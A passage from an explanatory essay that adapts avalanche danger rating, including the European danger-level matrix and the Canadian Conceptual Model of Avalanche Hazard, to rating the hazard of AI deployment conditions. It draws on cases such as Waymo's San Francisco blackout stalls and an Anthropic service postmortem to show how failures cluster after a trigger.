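# Rating the hazard of AI deployment conditions when failures cluster after a trigger

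## Hazard, triggers and clustered failures

A hazard rating summarizes how likely harmful events are under current conditions and how large they could be, usually as a level on an ordered scale. Avalanche services issue such ratings for mountain regions. A similar rating could cover an AI deployment, meaning an AI system used in a particular setting, over a stated period such as the coming week. It would be most useful where failures come in bursts. Many AI deployments are copies of one system, with the same software, suppliers and human supervisors, so a change that makes one copy fail can make hundreds fail in an afternoon.

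That happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars working in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all due to dark signals.

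The confirmation step dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the days after the blackout. Even that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists an ambulance that lost 40 minutes and firefighters whose way Waymo cars blocked at two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.)

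### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

*Hazard* is the potential of a situation to cause harm, described by the likelihood and size of failures, regardless of who or what they could affect. In the blackout, it was the chance that cars would stall that evening and how much obstruction they could cause. *Exposure* is the people, money or systems that a failure could reach during the period. In the blackout, these included passengers, other drivers and the ambulance. *Vulnerability* is how badly a failure would harm them if it reached them. A 40-minute delay harms a patient in an ambulance far more than it harms a shopper. *Risk* is hazard combined with exposure and vulnerability.

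The scheme comes from avalanche work. Statham's 2008 paper for forecasters and mountain guides, *Avalanche Hazard, Danger and Risk*, describes a person and an old-growth tree side by side below the same slope. Both face the same hazard, but a smaller avalanche is enough to harm the person, so the person's risk is higher. Risk requires a hazard, but the hazard can exist without any risk to people if nobody goes near the slope.

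Separating hazard from exposure and vulnerability helps show what a given action changes. When San Francisco's emergency managers advised residents to stay home, they reduced exposure to the robotaxi hazard but not the hazard itself, which Waymo reduced by pulling its cars off the road. The separation also lets someone rate a hazard without knowing who will be exposed to it. An avalanche forecaster does not know who will ski where, and Statham leaves exposure and vulnerability for the public to judge. A company that supplies an AI model to thousands of customers is often in a similar position.

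Hazard depends as much on size as on likelihood. *The environmental danger of avalanches*, a short explainer, notes that a day with many small avalanches can be as hazardous as a day with a few very large ones.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "hazard" for the source of a risk, with likelihood and harm still to be estimated, whereas the avalanche sense of the word already includes likelihood and size.

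### Weakness and trigger

An *underlying weakness* is a system flaw that does little harm until some condition activates it. A *triggering condition*, or trigger, is the deployment circumstance that activates it, such as a surge of use or unfamiliar inputs. In San Francisco, the weakness was a rule that made an uncertain car wait for a response from a limited pool of people. The trigger was a blackout wide and long enough that cars sent requests faster than those people could answer them.

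Online services give cleaner examples, because engineers can often date both the underlying fault and its trigger afterwards. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the service that runs its Claude language models. From August 5, 2025, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers configured for very long inputs, and users got worse answers. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. It became serious more than three weeks later, after engineers made a routine change on August 29 to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests.

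The second case in the postmortem shows that a repair can also trigger failures. In December 2024 engineers installed a workaround for one bug that happened to mask a deeper defect in the compiler, the program that turns model code into instructions for the chips. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The deeper defect then began to produce wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

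Finding a weakness and noticing its trigger are separate tasks. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The load-balancing change happened on a specific date, and staff could have looked it up. They did not immediately connect it with the jump in complaints that day because the change was so ordinary.

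### What an average failure rate hides

Suppose 1,000 hypothetical deployments each have a 1% average chance of failing in any week. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a week, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most weeks would have between 4 and 16 failures. A week with 30 would occur less than once in a million weeks.

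Now suppose a shared trigger occurs in 2% of weeks and causes 40% of deployments to fail each time. Triggered weeks contribute 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 to each deployment's average. To keep the average at 0.01, the other 98% of weeks must contribute 0.002, so each deployment has about a 0.2% chance of failing in an ordinary week. An ordinary week then brings about 2 failures and a triggered week about 400. The average is unchanged, but the standard deviation of weekly failures rises from about 3 to about 56.

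Several things follow for anyone who has to run such a fleet:

- A response team that can handle 20 failures a week would be too small less than once in ten years if failures were independent. With the shared trigger it is too small about once a year, and by a factor of twenty.
- About 35% of years contain no triggered week at all (0.98 multiplied by itself 52 times). An operator who measures the failure rate in such a year gets 0.2%, a fifth of the true average, from a full year of honest data.
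- A single failure carries news. Four fifths of all failures fall in triggered weeks, so once one deployment has failed, the chance that any other given deployment fails in the same week is about 32%. Under independence it would still be 1%.

A dispute of this kind arose over Waymo in November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's claim that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred the driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", though service on surface streets continued. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

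Both positions can be right. The record averages over every kind of road and day, while the ban concerns a narrow set of conditions that presumably account for few of those miles. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash figures. The record is also weaker evidence because, as Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua, the software and the vehicles kept changing while the miles accumulated.

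### Where clusters come from

A *cluster* is a group of failures closer together in time than independent failures at a constant rate would be. Clusters arise in at least three ways, and real events tend to involve more than one.

Sometimes the failures share an outside cause, such as the San Francisco blackout or flooding. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking intersections during heavy rain in November 2026. An outside cause can affect products from different makers at the same time, so buying from several suppliers gives limited protection.

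In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, input or flaw. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 cars of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service stopped in Wuhan, many in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That phrase doesn't identify which part failed, but so many cars from one service stopping on the same evening suggests that the cause was something they all depended on. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The suspension also affected companies whose cars had kept running.

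One failure can also cause another. According to a commentary on the blackout from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first, which is hard for an operator that treats each car as independent.

Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 shows the mechanism in more detail, although it involved conventional server software. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports the explanation given by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna. A defect that could overwhelm servers under certain loads had been in place worldwide for more than three months without effect. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams moved its traffic onto the same gateway, the layer of servers in front of many Microsoft 365 services. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already unavailable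 for an unrelated reason. As servers began to stop responding, the traffic system sent users to healthy servers, as it normally does. This increased the load on those servers and made the defect more likely to overwhelm them too. The problem spread to the whole fleet in under two hours, and at worst more than 80% of servers were unresponsive. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

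The defect was in a shared component and rerouting spread the failure, so this outage fits more than one category. The mix of causes matters for a rating because each kind has different warning signs. Weather forecasts and news of blackouts warn of outside causes. An inventory of suppliers and versions can, in principle, reveal shared components. When failures trigger further failures, there may be only minutes of notice, and how far they spread depends on spare capacity. This last pattern can be modelled as a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events.

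It can be hard to tell whether a run of failures is a cluster. Microsoft's outage happened in a week when flights, JPMorgan's banking services, Apple, Marriott and a National Security Agency network also had trouble. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), a software executive calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable", while Herbert Lin of Stanford thinks a common agent is very unlikely but does not rule it out. Neither says how many failures of that size happen in an ordinary week, which would be the most useful number here.

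The outages may also have clustered because of a common cause, without anyone coordinating them. TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that specialists suspect AI tools now find security flaws so fast that many companies are rushing out patches at the same time. Each outage would then have its own technical cause, but the rush to patch would explain their timing. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said there was no evidence of a link between the outages, so this remains a hypothesis.

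### Rating conditions instead of rating a model

A pre-release test measures how a model behaves on inputs the testers chose, and the result stands until someone tests again. A rating of conditions takes the system as it is and estimates the likelihood and size of failures in one deployment over a set period, given its current inputs, load and staffing. It is meant to go out of date as those conditions change. In the example of the 1,000 deployments, the chance of failure is 0.2% in an ordinary week and about 200 times higher, 40%, in a triggered one. A single score given at release could not express this difference, because the systems themselves do not change.

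Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose *CENTRY*, a method for tracking the risk of an AI system in use. They define risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by the size of its harm. The probabilities depend on how the system interacts with its setting, so the same system can carry different risks in different operating conditions. This follows from their definition, and they did not measure it. Cases like Anthropic's routing error provide the evidence that the effect can be large.

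If every failure does the same damage, the independent fleet and the fleet with a shared trigger have the same expected harm, 10 failures' worth a week, but only the fleet with the shared trigger ever loses 400 deployments at once. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, so a hazard rating has to show the likelihood and size of the harm separately before it combines them into a level.

Operators already act on conditions informally. Since the blackout, Waymo has added internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. During the November floods, it paused its San Francisco service until "road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to an app message quoted by Engadget. These are sensible responses to triggers that Waymo had met before. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon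 University raises a harder case in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). He argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

No established scale for rating AI deployment conditions seems to exist, though related work covers parts of the problem. Banerjee and Raju's survey includes monitors that raise an alarm when signals from a running system cross a threshold. It also includes management frameworks from the US standards institute NIST and the international body ISO, which guide organisations but do not calculate risk from a system's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk mostly measure what models can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate. They also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk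 tend to overlook dependencies between events, even though these dependencies can turn 10 failures into 400.

The rest has to come from fields with longer records, especially avalanche forecasting, but also earthquake, asteroid, vehicle-safety and reliability work. Any AI scale built from those parts is an illustration until someone tests it against real failures. The older fields had gaps too. As late as 2008, Statham objected that the avalanche danger scale then in use left out the consequences of an avalanche.

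## How avalanche forecasters turn conditions into a danger level

Replacing the scale that Statham criticised led North American services to write down how forecasters assess avalanche hazard. In 2010 a group of avalanche professionals produced the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard, which Statham and colleagues described in a 2018 paper. A forecaster who follows it uses observations to estimate how likely avalanches are and how large they could be. The European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), the body through which European services agree on common standards, have since taken the next step with a lookup table that turns similar estimates into a danger level from 1 to 5. Avalanche professionals use "danger" and "hazard" almost interchangeably, so a danger level is the avalanche version of a hazard level.

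### Weak layer, new snow and trigger

A slab avalanche needs a cohesive slab of snow on top of a weaker layer. Schweizer, Reuter and Mitterer, in *Towards a Dictionary of Avalanche Forecasting*, explain how a skier can release one. The skier's weight can start a failure in the weak layer if that layer is weak enough and not too deep, and the slab above it is not too loose. The crack then spreads if the weak layer and the slab are much the same across the slope. If they vary from one metre to the next, the crack may stop or never start, so a uniform slope is more dangerous.

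New snow adds weight and can form a slab of its own. Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025), in *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, give the example of a slope whose stability is fair today but will probably be poor or very poor tomorrow because snow is forecast. The forecaster therefore has to rate a snowpack that includes snow that has not fallen yet.

If conditions are bad enough, a slope releases with nobody on it, which forecasters call a natural avalanche. Otherwise it takes a trigger. The European danger scale sorts triggers by the load they add. One skier riding gently is a low load, while a bunched group, a snowmobile or an explosive charge is a high one. The smallest trigger that would release a slope is a rough measure of how weak the snow is, so a slope that only explosives can release is more stable than one that a single skier can.

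Forecasters predict avalanche activity across a region, typically 100 square kilometres or more, over the next 24 hours. They don't predict single avalanches because they would have to specify the slope and the moment, and nobody can know the state of the weak layer at every point on a mountain. According to Schweizer and colleagues, the uncertainty at the regional scale is small enough for a useful forecast, and people can check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

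### The four steps of the conceptual model

Clark's (2019) study of the link between the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard and the North American danger scale describes how Canadian public forecasters use the model. They answer four questions in order: what type of avalanche problem exists, where it is, how likely avalanches are, and how big they will be.

**Problem type.** The model has nine avalanche problems, each a recurring kind of hazard with its own cause and remedy. A storm slab forms when new snow has not yet bonded to the old surface, and the remedy is to stay out of avalanche terrain during the storm and for up to a day afterwards. A persistent slab lies on a weak layer that formed as snow crystals changed shape. People have to avoid the slopes or elevations where that layer exists, because waiting a day is not enough. Several problems can be present at once, and the forecaster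 assesses each one separately in the remaining steps.

**Location.** Public forecasters describe location by elevation (alpine, treeline or below treeline) and by the direction a slope faces. Wind slabs build up on the sheltered side of a ridge, where the wind drops its snow. Wet avalanches are more common on slopes that the sun warms.

To judge **likelihood**, forecasters combine *sensitivity to triggers* and *spatial distribution*. They rate sensitivity, from lowest to highest, as unreactive, stubborn, reactive or touchy. When a problem is touchy, people are almost certain to set off avalanches, and many also release naturally. Spatial distribution describes how densely the problem occurs within the location already named, and is rated isolated, specific or widespread. "Specific" means the problem occurs in terrain features with something in common, such as the ground just below a ridge.

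Forecasters judge how easily an avalanche problem can be triggered and how widespread it is. A matrix of four rows and three columns converts the two judgements into one of five terms: unlikely, possible, likely, very likely or almost certain. A touchy, widespread problem is rated "almost certain", and an unreactive, isolated one "unlikely". Forecasters can also use half steps, such as "possible to likely". They make the two judgements separately because either can change without the other. A storm may leave a slab that is very easy to trigger but exists in only a few gullies, or one that covers the whole range but hardly reacts.

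**Destructive size.** Canadian forecasters use five classes:

| Size | What the avalanche could do | Typical mass | Typical path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relatively harmless to people | under 10 tonnes | 10 m |
| 2 | Bury, injure or kill a person | 100 tonnes | 100 m |
| 3 | Bury and destroy a car, or destroy a wood-frame house | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 m |
| 4 | Destroy a railway car, a large truck or about 4 hectares of forest | 10,000 tonnes | 2,000 m |
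| 5 | Destroy a village or about 40 hectares of forest | 100,000 tonnes | 3,000 m |

Each class above the second has ten times the typical mass of the one below, so being off by one class is a large error. The classes refer to cars and houses only to indicate how destructive an avalanche could be, so a size 3 avalanche in an empty valley is still size 3.

The forecaster then draws each problem on a chart, with size along the bottom and likelihood up the side. The forecaster gives both quantities a minimum, a typical and a maximum value, so each problem becomes a rectangle around a central point. In one published example, persistent slabs are possible at any size from 2 to 4, which makes a long, fairly low rectangle. Storm slabs are likely to almost certain and close to size 2, so their rectangle is high and narrow. A single number for each problem would lose that contrast, which matters to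 someone choosing a slope.

The rectangle's width combines real variation between slopes and over time with the forecaster's own lack of knowledge, so a reader cannot tell from the drawing whether more observations would shrink it. The upper right corner also pairs the greatest likelihood with the greatest size, although small avalanches are generally much more frequent than large ones.

The model ends with this chart by design. Road managers use it to decide whether to close a highway and guides use it to choose terrain, and neither needs a level from 1 to 5. Public forecasters do need one, but the model has no rule for choosing it, so they use judgement. Clark describes a 2016 survey in which forecasters rated ten written scenarios, mostly agreeing on the lowest and highest levels but differing substantially in the middle. In Clark's own data from more than 15,000 Canadian assessments,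 forecasters tended to give different levels to different avalanche problem types even when likelihood and size were identical.

There is also no rule for combining several avalanche problems. Thumlert argues in *The Four Key Components of the Physical Hazard Posed by Snow Avalanches* that likelihood and size are too simple a basis for a rating, and adds two more components. One is the amount of terrain affected, since a slab on every side of the mountains is worse than the same slab on southern slopes alone. The other is the complexity of the snowpack. A storm slab on its own behaves more predictably than one above a deeper weakness.

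### Why "likely" has no fixed probability

Statham and colleagues did not assign fixed probabilities to their five likelihood terms, because the right number depends on the size of the area. A probability of 0.01 may count as "likely" for a single slope, since a given slope does not avalanche on most days. But 0.1 may be "unlikely" for a region, which has so many slopes that a one-in-ten chance of any avalanche is low.

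In a hypothetical region of 200 similar slopes that release independently, a 0.01 chance of release on each slope gives about an 87% chance of at least one avalanche (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). For the regional chance to be only 0.1, each slope must have a chance of about 0.0005. So although the "unlikely" region's 0.1 is larger than the "likely" slope's 0.01, each slope in that region is about 19 times less likely to release than the "likely" slope. Real slopes share storms and do not release independently, so the true regional chance would differ.

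Schweizer and colleagues think that terms like "likely" are wrong for single slopes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reserves "likely" for probabilities of about 0.66 or more. Even at danger levels 4 and 5, the chance that a particular avalanche path releases naturally is often 0.1 or less, which the IPCC would call "unlikely" or "very unlikely". A road authority may still have to close a highway below such a path because the consequences of an avalanche are so serious. Schweizer and colleagues would use separate vocabulary for each spatial scale, with "release probability" for a slope and "avalanche activity" for a region.

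Thumlert, by contrast, wants a definition of likelihood that works for one path or a whole mountain range. In earlier work with Statham and Jamieson, he proposed defining likelihood by counts, so that there is a "good chance" of avalanches if 10 to 30 of every 100 potential paths will release on average. Counts seem better for a rating that strangers will read, because they make the unit explicit. AI systems have the same problem. In the example of the 1,000 deployments, if each has a 1% chance of failing in a week, failure sounds unlikely to the owner of one deployment, but the team responsible for all of them should expect 10 failures. "Likely" is therefore unclear unless the rating states whether it refers to a request, a deployment or the fleet, and over what period.

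### The European matrix

European services have shared a five-level scale since 1993: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high. Its short descriptions don't cover every combination of conditions. Level 2 describes snow that is only moderately well bonded on some steep slopes, and level 3 describes snow that is moderately to poorly bonded on many steep slopes. Neither description fits snow that is moderately to poorly bonded on only some steep slopes.

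The EAWS matrix fills those gaps with a cell for each combination of three factors, and it does without words like "likely" altogether. Müller and colleagues define the factors as follows:

- *Snowpack stability* describes how easily the snow at a given point releases. At very poor points, avalanches can release naturally. At poor points a person can easily trigger one, but natural release is not typical. At fair points it usually takes explosives or a falling cornice, an overhanging edge of snow. Good means stable. These classes correspond to touchy, reactive, stubborn and unreactive in the conceptual model.
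- *Frequency* is the share of points in a stability class. If *n*ᵢ of the *n* points in avalanche terrain belong to class *i*, the frequency is *n*ᵢ/*n*. Since nobody can test every point, forecasters infer the share and choose from many, some, a few, and none or nearly none.
- *Avalanche size* is the largest size to be reckoned with if an avalanche releases, on a five-class scale close to the Canadian one.

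The frequency classes have no fixed percentages because the percentage that counts as "many" depends on the type of evidence. For example, a forecaster could reasonably use "many" for both slopes that avalanche naturally and test pits with very poor stability, even though the share of slopes may be lower than the share of pits.

The matrix uses the weakest relevant stability class and the largest expected avalanche, rather than averages. Schweizer and colleagues report that most situations include at least a few points with very poor stability, so the danger level often depends on how common those points are. Avalanche size matters less than people tend to assume, and its distribution hardly changes across the lowest three levels.

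To use the matrix, a forecaster first chooses the area and the period, then estimates how common very poor stability is. If there is none or nearly none, the forecaster moves on to poor stability, and then to fair. If even the weakest snow has good stability, the level is 1.

A forecaster who expects natural avalanches from many places, some of them big enough to destroy a car, selects "very poor" for stability, "many" for frequency and 3 for size. The cell for that combination contains level 4. If points with very poor stability are practically absent, but people could easily trigger avalanches of the same size in some places, such as gullies or slopes close to ridgelines, the forecaster selects "poor", "some" and size 3, which gives level 3. The largest size is the same in both situations, and the level is lower in the second only because avalanches are harder to start and could start in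 fewer places.

Other cells from the matrix show how the factors trade off. A number in brackets is a second danger level that a substantial share of forecasters preferred.

| Weakest stability | Frequency | Largest size | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | Many | 3 | 4 |
| Very poor | Some | 3 | 3 (4) |
| Very poor | Some | 2 | 3 |
| Very poor | Many | 1 | 2 (3) |
| Poor | Many | 2 | 3 |
| Poor | Some | 3 | 3 |
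| Poor | Some | 2 | 2 (3) |

Small avalanches that start almost anywhere can rate lower than larger ones that start in fewer places. A small change in one input can also change the rating. For example, changing "many" to "some" in the table's first row lowers the level by one.

Müller and colleagues work through a forecast of 40 cm of new snow with moderate to strong wind. The forecaster expects three types of avalanche and rates each by snowpack stability, frequency and size: small loose avalanches (very poor, many, size 1), new-snow slabs (poor, many, size 2) and wind slabs (very poor, some, size 2 or 3). The loose avalanches give danger level 2 or 3, and the new-snow slabs give level 3. The wind slabs give level 3 if they stay at size 2, and level 3 with a possible 4 if they reach size 3. Level 3 is the natural choice overall, though the forecaster could justify 4.

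When avalanche problems affect different parts of a region, the higher level applies unless the service can publish separate ratings. When they overlap in the same place, the combined danger level may need to be higher than the matrix gives for either alone, but there is no formula for how much higher. If forecasters are unsure about a factor, they can mark several cells and use the level that appears most often, or the higher one if there is a tie.

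### How forecasters filled the cells

Small groups had written Europe's earlier tables. Six forecasters, each from a different country, worked on the first, the Bavarian matrix of 2003, and nobody recorded how they chose the level for each cell. By the late 2010s, some services used that table, others used one of its two successors, and some used none.

For the new matrix, the EAWS working group surveyed forecasters across Europe in spring 2022. It asked them to work alone, assign a level to each combination and leave the cell blank if a combination seemed implausible. Anyone undecided between two levels could give both, with weights of 67 and 33. Sixty forecasters replied. The group added 14 responses from its own members and two sets of levels from quantitative studies, for a total of 76 responses from 12 countries. The members had answered in two rounds, in 2019 and 2022, so there were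 probably fewer than 76 independent opinions. Italy and Norway supplied 33 of the 76 responses.

The group assigned each of the 45 cells its median response. On average, 67% of the votes in a cell agreed with that level, though in seven cells 55% or less did. In 27 cells a second level fell within the interquartile range, the middle half of the responses, and the group printed it in brackets. Agreement was highest at the ends of the scale, with 97% for the mildest cell and 99% for the most severe. It was also high for the two cells worked through above, with 85% for very poor, many and size 3, and 84% for poor, some and size 3. Müller and colleagues note that these two cells closely match the wording of the existing levels 4 and 3, which probably explains the agreement.

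Some of the disagreement reflected national habits. The average answers of Scottish forecasters put five cells at level 5, while those of Norwegian and Swiss forecasters put two there. These services had used the same five levels for thirty years but still differed on when to use the highest one.

The 67% measures how much forecasters agree on how to use the levels. The survey compared only opinions, so it cannot establish whether a level 4 day brings more or larger avalanches than a level 3 day. Müller and colleagues accept this, but argue that structured expert judgement is the best available basis because nobody can strictly measure or calculate avalanche danger. That is a fair defence for a field whose experts see the outcomes of their forecasts every winter. It would be weaker for AI, because a panel asked to fill 45 cells would have little shared experience to draw on.

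Services then used the matrix in real forecasting over three winters. Forecasters chose some cells in fewer than 1% of cases, so nobody could check the levels in them. The working group removed the colour from six cells to show this uncertainty. In four others, forecasters nearly always used one of the two printed levels, so the group deleted the other. That left about half of the cells with two levels. The EAWS General Assembly adopted the revised matrix in 2025. The testing also showed that disagreement about the factors, especially the broad class "some", now limits consistency more than the table does.

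### Candidate counterparts for AI

The table below proposes an AI counterpart for each avalanche factor, with illustrative examples. No AI operator or regulator appears to have adopted or tested these pairings.

Frequency may be easier to estimate for AI than for snow. A forecaster infers the state of a mountain range from a few test pits, whereas a company can list its deployments and often log how close each one is to its limits. Müller and colleagues warn that forecasters will probably rate the danger too high if they confuse the extent of a problem with the frequency of places where an avalanche could start. The same mistake is possible with AI, because every copy of a model may contain a flaw while only a few are near the conditions that activate it.

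Sensitivity is harder to carry over, because AI has no equivalent of the single skier, a standard load that every forecaster understands. An operator could define a standard load for a particular service, such as a doubling of requests within an hour, but the result would not be comparable with another company's. Warming is the loosest match in the table because it alters the snow itself, while a distribution shift changes only the inputs to an AI system. The comparison also fails when people deliberately look for weaknesses to exploit, which has no counterpart in snow.

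| Avalanche factor | Proposed AI counterpart | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Weak layer | Underlying weakness | A rule that makes an uncertain robotaxi wait for a human answer |
| New snow | New load | A jump in requests, running copies or cases to review |
| Warming | Distribution shift | Inputs unlike those used to build and test the system |
| Skier or explosive charge | Triggering condition | A blackout, or a routine change to load balancing |
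| Problem type | A kind of failure with its own cause and remedy | Overloaded supervisors, or a faulty update |
| Elevation and slope direction | The part of the deployment affected | One city, model version or type of task |
| Sensitivity to triggers, or snowpack stability | The smallest trigger that would cause failures | An ordinary evening peak, or only a surge to five times normal demand |
| Spatial distribution, or frequency | The share of deployments that such a trigger would cause to fail | 400 of 1,000 |
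| Largest avalanche size to be reckoned with | The largest harm a failure could plausibly do | Blocked streets across a city for an evening |
| Forecast region and 24-hour period | The stated deployment and period | One company's robotaxis in San Francisco tomorrow |
| Danger level | Hazard level | A category from 1 to 5 |

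## Deciding what is rated and listing the triggering conditions

An avalanche forecast applies to a named region and day, and a hazard rating for an AI deployment needs equally definite limits.

Take a hypothetical online retailer whose AI agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds. Before rating the hazard for tomorrow, the retailer would write down six things:

| What to fix | Entry for the refund agent |
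|---|---|
| System version | The model, its instructions and the refund policy it reads, as they stand at midnight |
| Tools and permissions | Reads orders, and pays refunds of up to $200 without approval |
| Copies | 1,000 running at once |
| Users | Customers in one country, including some who try to cheat |
| Safeguards | Staff approve larger refunds and watch for odd patterns; a cap stops payments at $50,000 a day unless the finance team raises it |
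| Period | The next 24 hours, which are the first day of a sale |

Changing any entry can change the rating. If the retailer raised the approval limit to $2,000, mistakes would be no more likely, but the largest unapproved one would cost ten times as much. Operators can easily lose track of the version. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls and governing instructions that change between runs. An operator with those problems wouldn't know which system its rating described.

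Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The chance that one copy fails at least once in a year is about 31% (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). Across 1,000 independent copies, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% in a single day (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 99.9% in a week.

The 63% figure assumes that the copies fail independently. If they always failed together, the daily chance of any failure would be 0.1%, but all 1,000 would fail at once. A rating therefore also has to state how many failures it concerns.

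### Naming failures narrowly enough to rate

"The agent makes a mistake" is too broad to rate, because different mistakes have different causes and remedies. Avalanche forecasters assess each avalanche problem separately for the same reason. A usable entry names an underlying weakness, the condition that triggers it and the harm that follows. These are illustrations for the refund agent:

| Failure | Underlying weakness | Triggering condition | Harm |
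|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refund | The agent retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt worked | The payment service responds slowly | The retailer pays twice |
| Refund against the rules | The agent follows the policy page even when it contains an obvious error | Staff publish a faulty update | The retailer pays claims it should refuse |
| Refund for a false claim | The agent accepts photographs as proof of damage | A way to fake them spreads online | Fraudsters take money |
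| Refusal of a valid claim | The agent recognizes products only by their catalogue names | A recall notice uses a different name | Customers go unpaid |

Touzet and colleagues would add the steps in between, in causal order, and the points where a safeguard could succeed or fail. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, separates how a system fails from the resulting impact. It sorts failures into those of the agent itself, those of the agent's tools and those that outsiders provoke. Comparing a list against these three categories is a quick way to check it for gaps.

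*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) shows how specifically the rated failures can be named. It tests language models as vehicle controllers and treats four behaviours as relevant to hazard: refusing a command, acting on badly garbled speech recognition, steering when the driver meant to change speed, and occasionally responding very slowly. An engineer can count each of these. With a sample size of 30, the test can establish that such failures happen but gives little evidence of how often.

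A narrow definition of what is being rated is easier to write when the system has a narrow scope. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes it difficult to write precise safety requirements. Rating such agents would be difficult for the same reason. The retailer can list most of the forms a wrongful refund might take, but it could not list most of the ways an assistant with access to every company system might fail.

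### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The term *triggering condition* comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken, for example when the electronics work but the software misreads a scene. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

ISO (2022) calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency*. It can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers left out, or a technical limit, such as a short perception range. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", which contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent or catch certain kinds of foreseeable misuse. In ISO's example,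 an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and slows the car on a highway. The insufficiency is poor recognition, and the trigger is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. A trigger can also be several conditions that build up gradually.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car behind a truck carrying sheets of ice. The car's sensors detect the load poorly, so it does not leave extra distance. The ice lying on the truck triggers this weakness. The car's manoeuvre for avoiding falling loads is also badly specified, and the ice coming off triggers that second weakness. Fixing either weakness would leave the other in place.

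Putze and colleagues also find that ISO's definitions are circular. Several, including those of "hazard" and "triggering condition", rely on "hazardous behaviour", which the standard never defines. They propose starting from harm and defining the other terms from it. It makes sense to start an AI list from harm too, because a slow answer from the refund agent may be harmless or may lead to a duplicate payment.

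ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and change the design to make them less dangerous. Testing should shrink the unknown hazardous area by finding scenarios nobody had thought of, so that engineers can address them. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A hundred odd phrasings that each cost the retailer $5 may therefore matter less than one that gets past the approval limit.

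A list of triggering conditions for AI has to include two kinds that ISO 21448 excludes. The first is ordinary software faults, which ISO 21448 leaves to ISO 26262. One such fault, a compiler defect that Anthropic exposed by removing a workaround, caused a burst of failures. The second is cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, because fraud is one of the first triggers a retailer would expect.

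### Working forward from a change

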